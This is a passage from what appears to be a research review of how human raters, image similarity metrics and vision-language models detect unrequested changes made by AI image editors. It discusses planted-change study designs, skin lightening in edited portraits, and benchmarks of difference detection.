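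The number of changes caught also depends on how researchers combine ratings. Three raters like A, working independently, would catch 65% of the changes under a majority vote, with false alarms on 3% of clean edits. If one rater's report were enough, they would catch 94%, with false alarms on 27%. Both figures are better than B's. Majority voting suits questions of opinion, but it discards real changes that only one rater noticed. In practice, pooling would help less than this because raters tend to miss the same changes.

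All of these calculations require someone to know which edits contain an unrequested change. That is hard with ordinary edits, because most editors redraw the whole picture and nobody has a complete list of what they altered. Researchers could get round this by planting changes:

1. Make the requested edit, then paste the edited region, along with any shadow or reflection it entails, back into the source image. Every other pixel stays as it was, so this version is a clean control.
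2. Copy the control and add one known unrequested change, such as a missing cup or smoother skin.
3. Show each rater the source image with either the control or the changed copy, mixed in among ordinary edits.
4. Ask the usual questions, then ask the rater to mark anything that changed without being requested.
5. Calculate the hit rate from the changed copies and the false-alarm rate from the controls.

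The order of the questions in step 4 matters. As in the eyeglasses experiment by Beck and colleagues, a rater who expects changes will probably find more of them than one doing ordinary work. A researcher would learn most by recording the usual ratings before mentioning unrequested changes, and by testing each rater only a few times.

None of the rating studies described here planted changes in this way, so they do not show how often paid raters miss an unrequested change. Nightingale's experiments come closest because they mixed known alterations with untouched photos, but her participants were unpaid volunteers who never saw the originals. The low agreement about artifacts suggests that individual raters miss a good deal, but it does not measure how much.

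### Not seeing, not minding and preferring

Rhiannon Morgan has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes her skin grow too quickly and blister. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), her workplace newsletter carried a photo of her with smoothed skin and without the redness and hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI to rearrange images without intending to change how people looked.

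The cause is unconfirmed. The design software company Canva said it does not automatically retouch photos and was looking into the case. Tech Times UK also describes tests in which BBC Wales asked five AI tools to make people with visible differences look "normal", and three initially did. BBC Wales requested those changes, so they don't help explain what happened to Morgan's photo.

Whoever put the newsletter together may have missed the change to Morgan's skin, not minded it, or preferred it. Morgan objected, saying the edit had taken seconds to wipe out years of hospital appointments and bullying.

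If people can't see a change, a better display or a more specific question will help. If they see it and don't mind, it may not be a serious fault for most viewers, but it can still be one for the person in the picture. If they prefer the changed version, even careful raters will favour editors that make such changes, so more attentive raters won't help.

Planted changes would let researchers tell these cases apart. After the rater has scored an edit and marked any unrequested changes, the researcher could switch between the control and the changed copy in the same position on the screen, which makes most changes obvious. The rater could then say whether the change matters and which version they would keep. The earlier marks would be better evidence of what the rater had seen than the rater's memory, because people overestimate how much they notice.

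A rater can also miss a change and still prefer its result. Someone who doesn't notice that an editor has smoothed a face may score the picture higher because the face looks good. Missing the change and liking its result then both favour a higher score, and the rater would truthfully deny having rewarded the change.

Scores from Jiang and colleagues show how far an image editor's popularity can differ from its consistency. They ranked 16 editors on their own test set and listed each one's rating in Artificial Analysis's public arena, which ranks editors by human votes. The arena ratings date from 26 March 2026, and OpenAI has released newer image models since. All the scores use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one in a direct comparison.

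| Editor | Arena votes | Instruction following | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,270 (1st) | 1,260 (1st) | 846 (15th) |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,251 (2nd) | 1,126 (2nd) | 1,108 (2nd) |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 1,017 (13th) | 849 (13th) | 840 (16th) |
| GLM-Image | 930 (14th) | 787 (16th) | 1,109 (1st) |

OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 ranked first with voters but second to last for consistency, meaning how much of the original image survived the edit, and its gap from last place was within the margin of error. Its arena rating implies that voters would choose its edit over one from Google's Nano Banana Pro about 53% of the time, but its consistency score implies that it would win only about 18% of comparisons with that model on consistency.

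The pattern holds across all 16 editors. The arena ranking closely follows the ranking for instruction following, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical orders), but its rank correlation with consistency is only 0.12. Voters evidently care a great deal about getting the edit they asked for.

Weak editors can score well on consistency by barely changing the picture, which Jiang and colleagues think is how GLM-Image reached first place. Voters have good reason to mark such edits down, which would lower the correlation even if every voter checked the background carefully. So a low correlation isn't good evidence that voters ignore the rest of the picture.

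The comparison is also limited because the arena's voters judged different pictures and instructions from those in Jiang and colleagues' test set. The consistency scores come from PVC-Judge, a vision-language model that agreed with the experts on about 82% of the pairs in VCReward-Bench and could consistently score one editor too high or too low. Its training also relied partly on similarity metrics, which can register a faint tint or a one-pixel shift that no voter would see. Invisible differences may therefore explain some of GPT Image 1.5's low score, but probably not all of it, since Jiang and colleagues also show examples in which it failed to preserve the identity of small faces.

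An arena vote records only which edit won, so it can't show whether voters missed such changes, didn't mind them or preferred them.

### Lighter skin in edited portraits

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for unrequested changes to people's apparent race, gender, age and skin tone. They started with 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Three editing models, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, each applied 20 instructions to every portrait, producing 5,040 edits. The instructions included presenting the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

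Two vision-language models scored the results and detected lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the edits, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. The models also detected a change in apparent race in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of the edits of White people.

Some of the lightening may result from the requested edit, since moving someone into a bright office changes the light on their face. This could account for much of the 44% among White people. It doesn't readily explain why the figure is so much higher for Indian and Black people, although darker skin also has more room to become lighter.

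Seo and colleagues then recruited 30 people through the survey platform Prolific to check 1,000 portraits, half of them from the original set of edits. Three people compared each portrait with its source and answered five questions on five-point scales about the success of the edit and changes in skin tone, race, gender and age. On the skin-tone scale, 3 meant no change and higher numbers meant lighter skin.

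The human raters also saw lightening, but much less of it. Their average scores for the three editors ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, while the models' averages for the same portraits ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, so the average shift people reported was about a third as large. The human scores differed significantly between racial groups, in the same general direction as the models' scores.

People gave lower marks than the models for the success of the edit, and their scores for changes in race and gender were close to the models' scores, so general leniency does not explain why the gap was specific to skin tone. Blindness could explain it. A slight lightening spread over a whole face has no edge or missing object to draw attention, much like the gradual colour changes that people missed in the dissolve experiment. The raters also worked fast. Seo and colleagues estimated 25 to 30 minutes for 100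 portraits, which leaves 15 to 18 seconds to compare two faces and answer five questions.

The wording of the questions is another possible explanation. Raters had to say whether the skin tone had changed "unintentionally", so a rater who saw lighter skin but attributed it to the new setting could reasonably answer that it had not. The models may also have reported too many differences. Their prompt included the race, gender and age of the person in the source image and required them to compare the skin tones before giving a score, which could have led them to find a difference where there was little or none.

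Seo and colleagues don't report how much the human raters agreed, and they caution that judgments of individual portraits are subjective. There were only 30 raters. Seventeen were White, eight were Black and just one was Asian, although three of the seven groups in the portraits were East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian.

A second round of edits gives some evidence that people can notice these changes. Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin, face and hair to each instruction and asked the editor to preserve those features. Human raters reported less change of identity in the new portraits but also judged the edits less successful. But the published size of the improvement is doubtful. The models' average race-change score for FLUX.2-dev was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The reported reductions for the seven racial groups average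 0.87, so they must either cover only some of the portraits or contain an error.

A supplementary test of gender is harder to interpret. Seo and colleagues report that two of the editors shifted people towards the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation in 84% and 86% of cases, but many of the instructions contained a pronoun that matched the stereotype. For example, one sentence about a chief executive and a hairdresser referred to the chief executive as "he", so an editor that produced a man was arguably following the instruction rather than making an unrequested change.

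Measuring the colour of each face before and after the edit could show whether the people or the models judged skin tone more accurately. Seo and colleagues recommend this for future work. The measurement would still need to separate a change in the skin from a change in the light falling on it.

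## What image similarity scores measure and where they part from human judgment

Seo and colleagues suggest measuring the colour of a face before and after an edit, a check that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the change. Similarity metrics apply the same idea to a whole picture, and developers still use them widely. *SR-Edit* reports several as its measures of preservation, and such metrics make up three quarters of the overall score in *Omni IIE Bench* (2026), a test set for image editors.

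Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LMM4Edit*, note that these metrics measure how the edited image differs from the source but can't take the requested edit into account. A hat that the user asked for lowers the score, and so does an unrequested change to the face. *Omni IIE Bench* compares each edit with a reference picture of the intended result, but then a good hat lowers the score if its shape differs from the one in the reference. Some developers compute the metric only outside the edited region.

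### Pixel error and PSNR

The oldest metrics compare pixels directly:

1. Subtract the brightness of each pixel in one picture from that of the matching pixel in the other, on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. Square the differences and average them over the picture. The result is the mean squared error, or MSE.
3. Convert the MSE to decibels: PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a closer match, and identical pictures have an infinite PSNR. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) scales brightness from 0 to 1, so it uses 1 instead of 255 as the peak value, which gives the same PSNR.

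The averaging in step 2 dilutes small changes. Suppose an editor changes a 32 by 32 pixel object in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture by 100 brightness levels, enough to turn a dark grey cup light grey. A second editor leaves the cup alone but brightens the whole picture by 4 levels, which few people would notice.

| | Altered object | Slightly brighter picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 1,024 of 1,048,576 | all |
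| Change in each | 100 levels | 4 levels |
| MSE | 100² / 1,024 = 9.8 | 4² = 16 |
| PSNR | 38.2 dB | 36.1 dB |

The picture with the altered cup has the higher PSNR, so it is the closer match by that measure. The same would be true of any object that changed by 100 levels and covered less than 0.16% of the picture, or about 41 by 41 pixels. Objects of that size matter to users. *DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,889 requests to edit small objects, whose sizes cluster between 0.07% and 0.8% of the picture.

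Editors that redraw the whole frame make the problem worse. If redrawing leaves a typical error of 5 levels in every pixel, PSNR drops to 34.2 dB without any visible change. Altering the cup by 100 levels then lowers it by a further 1.4 dB. Lightening a face of the same size by 20 levels lowers it by only 0.07 dB, which would be impossible to distinguish from the normal variation between edits.

### SSIM

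The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels. A window, often 11 pixels wide, slides over both pictures. At each position, the metric compares the average brightness (μ), the contrast (measured by the variance, σ²) and the structure, meaning how closely the pattern of light and dark in one window follows the pattern in the other (measured by the covariance, σxy):

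SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and a score of 1 means the pictures are identical.

SSIM is far less sensitive than PSNR to the uniform shift in the example. Adding 4 levels everywhere leaves contrast and structure unchanged, so a mid-grey picture still scores about 0.9995. But SSIM averages the scores of a million windows, and the altered cup affects only about 1,760 of them. Even if every one of those scored 0, the picture would score 0.998, which also rounds to 1.00.

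A small sideways shift can lower SSIM sharply even when a viewer would notice no difference. If a shirt has stripes one pixel wide and the editor moves the picture sideways by one pixel, every light stripe lands where a dark one was. The structure term turns negative and SSIM for the shirt falls to around −0.9, although a viewer would see the same shirt. Fine patterns in hair, grass and brick behave similarly, but the effect is less extreme.

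Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UnicEdit-10M*, ran into both problems while building a training set of about 10 million edits. They needed to discard cases in which the editor had failed to change anything, but four pairs of pictures in the supplement show that SSIM can be lower for a failed edit than for a real one. In one pair, the editor had added a small bottle, and SSIM was 0.9474. In the other three, the researchers saw no edit, yet SSIM was 0.9274, 0.8943 and 0.3241. They attribute the first two of these scores to tiny pixel shifts introduced by the editing model and the third to a minor colour artifact.

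No cut-off could sort these four pairs correctly. A filter that discarded everything above 0.93 as unchanged would discard the bottle and keep all three failed edits. Ye and colleagues chose the examples to make this point, so the examples don't show how often it happens. But they show that, on a modern editor's output, SSIM can stay too high after a small change that matters and fall too far after one that nobody can see.

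*When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) found a similar mismatch across many settings of one editor. SSIM outside the edited region varied between settings, while preservation scores from GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, stayed level over much of the range. The paper concludes that SSIM tracks pixel displacement and that GPT-4.1's scores are closer to what a viewer would notice. This is reasonable because SSIM is known to fall sharply when a picture moves slightly. But the comparison included no human viewers, and GPT-4.1's scores would also stay level if it missed real changes.

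PSNR and SSIM were not fitted to human choices. Researchers have mostly tested such metrics against people's quality ratings of deliberately damaged pictures. Two standard collections are LIVE, which applies 5 kinds of damage to 29 pictures, and TID2013, which applies 24 kinds to 25 pictures. Damage such as noise, blur and compression usually covers the whole frame, so a metric can do well on these collections without detecting small local changes, such as a missing cup.

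### LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, replaced pixels with the internal signals of a neural network. Their metric, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), works as follows:

1. Run both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, such as AlexNet.
2. At several layers of the network, record its features. These form a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers that describe how strongly the network responds there to patterns such as edges and textures.
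3. Scale the list at each position to length 1.
4. Subtract one picture's lists from the other's, multiply each feature's difference by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in a layer, then add the layers together.

As a formula, with ŷ for the scaled features, l for the layer, h and w for the position in a grid of H by W, and a for the learned weights:

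LPIPS = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖aₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕw − ŷ′ₗₕw)‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. A lower score means a closer match.

The team collected 484,000 judgments on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test metrics and set the weights. For each judgment, which took about three seconds, a worker saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Some distortions were traditional, such as blur, noise, colour shifts and compression. Others came from neural networks or real programs for tasks such as sharpening, colourising and filling in video frames.

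Workers often disagreed, so the team gave each metric partial credit. If four of five workers chose one version, a metric that chose the same version scored 80%. The table gives each metric's average score over six test sets, and guessing would score 50%.

| Chooser | Agreement with workers |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| Network features, before fitting any weights | 67.0% to 68.9% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
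| Pixel error | 63.2% |

PSNR would make the same choices as pixel error because it is MSE converted to a different scale. SSIM did no better than pixel error on these patches, although *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as closer to human vision than simple pixel differences.

The network features closed roughly half of the gap between pixel error and a person in matching people's choices. Fitting the weights on those features to people's choices raised agreement on the outputs of real programs by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the whole network instead of just the weights, agreement on those outputs fell. The metric in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) later reached 69.06% on the same kind of choice without being fitted to human judgments, about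 the same as the fitted version of LPIPS.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that more directly measured whether people notice a change. Workers saw a patch for one second and then, after a 250-millisecond gap, saw either the same patch or a distorted version and said whether the two were the same. The gap removes the motion signal, as the blank screen does in the flicker experiment. People called 28% of the distorted patches "same". Methods that were better at predicting which version people found closer also tended to be better at predicting which pairs people confused, with a correlation of 0.93 across methods. This is some evidence that, at least on small patches, LPIPS measures what people can see as well as what they judge to be alike.

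That claim applies to image editing only to a limited extent. A 64-pixel patch rarely contains a whole face, and the team chose small patches partly so that the picture's meaning wouldn't affect the workers' judgments. Workers compared patches of brick or skin without knowing what the picture showed or what anyone had asked for.

LPIPS is better than pixel error at detecting smoothed texture, a common unrequested change. Blurring can make a large visible difference but leave the MSE small, because it shifts each pixel's value only slightly towards its neighbours. The deep features that LPIPS uses also tend to respond more strongly to blur than SSIM does.

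Changes to small objects can still have little effect on the score because step 5 averages over the whole grid. Many evaluations also shrink the pictures first. *AffectDelta* (2026), a paper on changing the emotional tone of pictures, resizes each one to 256 by 256 pixels before computing LPIPS. If the original is 1,024 pixels wide, this shrinks the 32-pixel cup to 8 pixels wide and removes most of the grain of the skin.

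### CLIP, DINO and DreamSim

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that summarises a whole picture. To compare two pictures, a program passes each through the same encoder and measures the angle between the two lists, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) defines two scores this way. CLIP-I uses the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. DINO-I uses DINO, an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

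These scores lose information about identity and texture for several reasons. The encoder usually works on a small copy of the picture. *AffectDelta*, for example, uses a version of CLIP that takes in 224 by 224 pixels and divides them into 256 square patches. The cup from the earlier example would be 7 pixels wide and fill a quarter of one patch. The encoder also summarizes the whole picture in one short list of numbers, so a change to one patch may alter the list only slightly when the rest of the picture stays the same.

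The training matters more. CLIP learns to match captions to pictures, and "a woman in a spotted dress" fits Mischa Anouk Smith's photo equally well before and after the change to her teeth. Training doesn't reward CLIP for recording the shape of a stranger's cheekbones or the pores in her skin unless captions mention them. DINO learns to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, including crops with altered colours or added blur. That helps it recognise a dog in different lighting, but also teaches it to ignore much of what changes when an editor adds a tint or smooths a wall. According to the survey, DINO nonetheless captures finer structure. It probably does lose less than CLIP.

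An embedding can preserve identity if it is trained to. Face recognition networks such as ArcFace learn to give different people different embeddings. Ye and colleagues used ArcFace to compare faces before and after editing in two training sets, GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M and their own. The average similarity was 0.30 in the first and 0.89 in the second. Yet a vision-language model had scored the two sets about the same for semantic consistency, at 8.68 and 8.45 out of 10. In one example from GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M, the edit had changed a woman's apparent ethnicity. The two sets contain different pictures and requests, so some of the gap in similarity may come from the edits people asked for, but an average of 0.30 is hard to explain that way.

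Neither CLIP nor DINO was trained on human judgments of similarity. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) collected such judgments. The team generated images with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that named a category, and grouped them in sets of three. People chose which of two images was more like the third. The images in a set might differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or the number of items. The team kept about 20,000 sets on which people consistently agreed. *DiffSim* (2024), which tests a later metric on the same collection, reports 20,019 sets, with 2,120 reserved for testing.

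DreamSim joins the embeddings from several encoders, including CLIP and DINO, into one vector per image and computes the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The training data records which of two images people judged more similar to a reference image. Training adjusts the encoders to place the chosen image closer to the reference than the other image by a set margin. The trained metric made the same choice as people 96.16% of the time.

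That figure isn't comparable with the much lower 73.9% agreement among the people who judged patches for LPIPS, because Zhang and colleagues kept the cases that divided people and Fu and colleagues filtered them out. The pictures Fu and colleagues used also differ from each other much more than a source image differs from a typical edit. Two separately generated pictures of a dog share hardly any pixels, so people's choices between them are weak evidence of whether anyone would notice a missing cup in an otherwise identical room.

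Fu and colleagues found that DreamSim is more sensitive to colour and layout than ordinary embeddings. It also depends more on foreground objects than earlier perceptual metrics do. People in the flicker experiment likewise found changes to objects of central interest much faster. A metric fitted to people's judgments can therefore reproduce their neglect of the background as well as their good sense about what matters.

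Better recognition networks don't necessarily give better metrics. Zhang and colleagues found that features good for recognising objects also tended to match human judgments of similarity. *DreamSim* notes that this relationship eventually stops holding as networks improve, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes experiments in which more accurate classifiers matched human judgments less well. This may be because a very good classifier has learned to ignore any detail that doesn't affect the name of the object.

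### Agreement with people's ratings of edits

Similarity metrics agree with human judgment much less in tests on real edits than in tests on distorted patches or generated pictures. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) measured how well metrics correlate with human scores for the output of six editors. The correlation for LPIPS averaged 0.27 and ranged from −0.03 for one editor to 0.74 for another. For DINO similarity, it averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.70. Testing either metric on only one editor could therefore have given a misleading impression of how closely it matches human judgment.

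Embeddings are better at predicting which of two edits people will choose. In *Preserve or Modify?* (2024), people judged pairs of edits on both preservation and the requested change. CLIP-I matched their choice 85%, 73% and 86% of the time on three test sets, while LPIPS matched it 47%, 36% and 29% of the time, which is worse than chance. Both metrics should give the better score to the edit closer to the source, so such opposite results are suspicious. If the experimenters mistakenly treated a large LPIPS distance as a good score, the correct figures would be 54%, 64% and 71%.

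*What Changed?* (2025) found that CLIP-I matched people's ratings of background preservation better after the researchers masked out the edits their system detected. At least some of the disagreement between CLIP-I and people therefore arises because CLIP-I counts changes the user wanted.

In *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation*, Liu, Weingord and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional metrics are poor substitutes for human ratings. They had GPT-Image-1 carry out 100 requests, and five people rated each result from 1 to 7 on twelve questions. One question was whether the parts that should have stayed the same did. But the correlations they report for the metrics are with scores from two vision-language models, the kind of judge they propose as a replacement, and not with these human ratings.

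Those correlations are close to zero. On the question about unchanged regions, they lie between −0.28 and 0.21 for every metric that compared the edit with the source. But with the same prompt, GPT-5-mini's answers to that question correlated only 0.36 with the human ratings, so a metric could correlate poorly with such a judge and still correlate well with human ratings.

The direct comparison with people uses only averages, converted to a scale with a maximum of 1:

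| | All 100 edits | 10 edits to the number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| DINO similarity | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| SSIM | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Similar averages don't show that a metric works. DINO's overall average is almost identical to the human one, but it could have the same average even if it ranked every edit in the wrong order. The gap between SSIM's average and the human one is equally uninformative, because it depends on how the researchers converted the scores.

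Of the six types of request, people gave the lowest ratings to those that changed the number of objects, while all four metrics gave this type their highest scores. The human average covers the success of the edit as well as preservation, which may partly explain the gap, since an editor that fails to add a requested third apple will leave the picture very similar. That can't be the whole explanation, because people also gave these edits the lowest marks for unchanged regions, 3.4 out of 7 compared with 4.4 to 5.7 for the other types. With only ten edits, the result is only a warning sign. The paper's tests of masked metrics add no information because the masked and unmasked scores are identical throughout, which suggests that the mask had no effect.

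All of these studies treat the human rating as the correct answer. That is reasonable for predicting what people will like, but not when people have missed a change. If raters overlook a vanished cup and a metric detects it, the metric's correlation with the ratings falls because the metric was right. Ratings also depend on how the images are shown. In one of the largest collections of its kind, Xu and colleagues had 15 people rate each of 18,360 edits, with a separate score for preserving what should not have changed. But they displayed every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, although the source photographs for most types of request were at least 1,024 pixels on each side. A cup 32 pixels wide in such a photograph would have been at most 16 pixels wide on the raters' screen.

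Low agreement can therefore mean that the metric responded to a change people can't see, that it failed to register an obvious one, that the raters missed a real one, or that they saw a change but didn't lower their ratings for it. A correlation with overall ratings can't distinguish these cases. The same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues ran on patches measures whether people see a difference separately from whether they like it, but none of these studies repeated it with edited images.

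### The case for similarity metrics

The metrics' first advantage is that they are cheaper than human judges. At the rates Yosef and colleagues paid, having three workers check each of Alekseenko and colleagues' 15 million training examples would cost more than $31 million. Calculating PSNR for all of them costs almost nothing, and the neural metrics need only one pass of a fairly small network for each picture.

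The scores are also repeatable. If the settings stay fixed, the same two pictures give the same number every time, no matter how many pairs have been scored before them. Resizing the pictures, changing the network behind LPIPS, or multiplying the result by 100 or 1,000 for display changes the number. Papers differ on each of these, so their scores are seldom comparable, even when the metric has the same name.

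The main advantage of a similarity metric here is that it compares every pixel or patch, including those in the background and corners, so the result doesn't depend on where a viewer looks. A faint colour cast will lower PSNR even if a viewer misses it, and so will the drift that builds up over many rounds of editing.

Comparing pixels does detect the change in the cup example, but averaging over the whole picture hides it. If a program instead divides the picture into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and reports the worst block, the altered cup gives a PSNR of 8.1 dB, assuming it fills one block exactly. The slightly brighter picture still gives 36.1 dB, so the altered cup now correctly scores lower, by 28 dB.

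In most edits, the block with the lowest similarity score will contain the requested change, and a shift of one pixel could produce low scores along every sharp edge. Someone would first have to align the pictures and exclude the requested region. Human raters could then look at the low-scoring blocks that remain and decide whether the difference is visible and whether it matters, neither of which a similarity score can determine.

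## How well vision-language models spot small differences between two images

A vision-language model (VLM) can describe a change in words, which no similarity metric can do. It might therefore be able to judge whether a difference matters, but only if it detects the difference. Researchers test detection on its own by giving a model two nearly identical pictures and asking what differs. The model is given no editing instruction and rates neither picture, so a preference for the new version can't explain a missed change.

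Most VLMs cut each picture into square patches. An encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a language model takes in the lists for both pictures along with the question. The language model has to find the difference by comparing the two sets of lists, because no step subtracts one picture from the other as PSNR does. It may not learn to compare them well unless its training requires it.

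### Choosing the right description

The newest of these tests, *VDIFF-BENCH* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026), appeared in September. Its 1,756 questions cover ten kinds of change in 1,543 pairs of pictures. Each question has four options: a true description of a change, two false descriptions that resemble it, and a statement that the pictures don't differ. In one pair, a small bird has vanished from the top of the picture. The false descriptions say that the birds left of a plane have vanished, or that a marking on the plane's wing has become lighter. GPT-5.4 chose the true description, a Gemini model answered that nothing had changed, and three smaller models chose the false description about the birds.

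The image pairs come from surveillance footage, children's spot-the-difference puzzles, edited photographs and earlier research collections. Wan and colleagues also altered portraits with simple programs. One smoothed the skin in 150 portraits until it looked slightly plastic, an idea from Mischa Anouk Smith's article. Another added random grain to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 15 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A third tinted the whole picture by at most 12 levels in any colour channel.

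The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 11 models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Kind of change | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.3 | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 88.6 | 83.5 | 75.9 | 56.3 |
| Motion or pose | 91.3 | 92.8 | 96.4 | 84.8 |
| Colour of one region | 94.7 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 85.3 |
| Colour of the whole picture | 86.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 6.1 |
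| Object appears or disappears | 75.1 | 61.7 | 68.7 | 52.7 |
| Noise or resolution | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Texture | 87.6 | 83.1 | 15.3 | 3.4 |
| Object replaced or resized | 94.5 | 91.5 | 83.9 | 73.9 |
| Text | 92.8 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 66.5 |
| Lighting | 87.2 | 76.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 |
| All questions | 89.6 | 84.4 | 67.3 | 48.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, but Kimi K2.5 (89.2%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (88.8%) were too close behind for the test to separate them.

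Grok 4.3 did well on most kinds of change but missed nearly all of the added grain. It answered that nothing had changed on 79% of the noise questions and 72% of the texture questions. Grain that strong gives a PSNR of about 24.6 dB, far lower than the altered cup's, so even the simplest pixel formula detects it clearly.

Three small open models had the same trouble. On changes to noise, texture, lighting or overall colour, which Wan and colleagues call low-level, they chose "no difference" 51% to 81% of the time, so two of them scored below chance. These errors look like failures to detect the change rather than decisions to dismiss it as trivial. The models were asked for a real difference, and a model that noticed a tint, for example, had every reason to choose the option that described it.

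No model scored above 79.6% on objects that appear or disappear, a category that would include a missing cup. All 201 of these questions use surveillance frames or puzzle drawings, which are often blurry or crowded, so the scores may reflect the difficulty of the pictures as well as of the changes. The wording of the options also gives away some answers. A program that used only capital letters and punctuation, without the pictures, got 61.2% right, about the same as GPT-5.4. Nobody has shown that the models use such cues, but if they do, their scores overstate what they can see.

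The test's largest gap is that it includes no pairs of identical images. "No difference" is always wrong, so assuming that something has changed never lowers a model's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose "no difference" on only 0.5% of questions, which could mean that it detects the changes well or that it rarely selects that answer even when it detects nothing. The test also has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a tint of 12 levels.

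### Identical pairs and invented changes

*DiffSpot* (May 2026) uses 3,900 pairs of web pages with one small difference and 500 identical pairs. Zhang and colleagues made each changed pair by altering a single style setting in the page's code, such as the line spacing or the roundness of a button's corners, and rendering the page again. They kept the pair only if every changed pixel lay inside the altered element.

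Each model was told that the page might have changed and was asked to list every difference it could see, however small. A text-only language model then compared the list with the record of the real change. Three people checked 477 of its verdicts, and a majority agreed with 97% of them.

| Model | Changes found | False alarms on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
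| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.2% | 0% |

Kimi K2.5 found more changes than GPT-5.4 but also reported changes in about one in eight identical pairs. This tendency doesn't lower a model's score on multiple-choice questions where every pair contains a change, and Kimi K2.5 almost tied for first place on those questions. InternVL3.5-30B raised no false alarms because it reported almost no changes. These percentages can't be turned into a d′ score because a model got credit for a changed pair only if it named the right change, while any reported change in an identical pair counted as a false alarm.

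The false-alarm rates may be lower than they would be for edited photographs. Two identical files produce identical numbers inside the model, which may make them easy to recognise. An editing tool that redraws the whole frame never returns an identical picture, so a judge of edits has to separate real changes from slight differences across the whole image.

GPT-5.4 got 84.4% of the multiple-choice questions right but found only 30.5% of the web-page changes. The web-page changes are probably subtler, but the format must also matter. An accurate description among the options shows a model what to look for, much as a cue helped observers in the flicker experiment, but a judge of edited images usually gets no such list.

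Detection also depended on what had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 87% of changes that redistributed a row of items, and Claude Opus 4.7 noticed 70% of changes to wording. The median model noticed only 4% of changes to line spacing. Larger changes to the same property were easier to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 60.5% of the changes in the easiest group and 22.7% in the hardest. Across the 13 properties, the average number of changed pixels had almost no correlation with detection (−0.08). Thirteen properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but line spacing was clearly hard for reasons other than size.

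Scoring on the web-page pairs does not penalize a model for inventing changes if it also finds the real one. *DiffCap-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts invented changes in pairs that do differ. Its 1,075 pairs contain 6.25 differences on average, about as many as in the edits Yosef and colleagues collected. Gemini 3 Pro described 76.9% of the differences correctly and invented about 2.6 for every 100 real ones. GPT 5.2 described 70.5% and invented 12 per 100, and Kimi K2.5 described 71.8% and invented 38 per 100.

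The comparison may favour Gemini 3 Pro. Wei and colleagues based their list of real differences on descriptions by three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and had experts correct the list and add what was missing. Another Gemini model then did the scoring. Its scores ranked six models in nearly the same order as human experts did, which supports the scoring but doesn't show whether the list left out changes that everyone overlooked.

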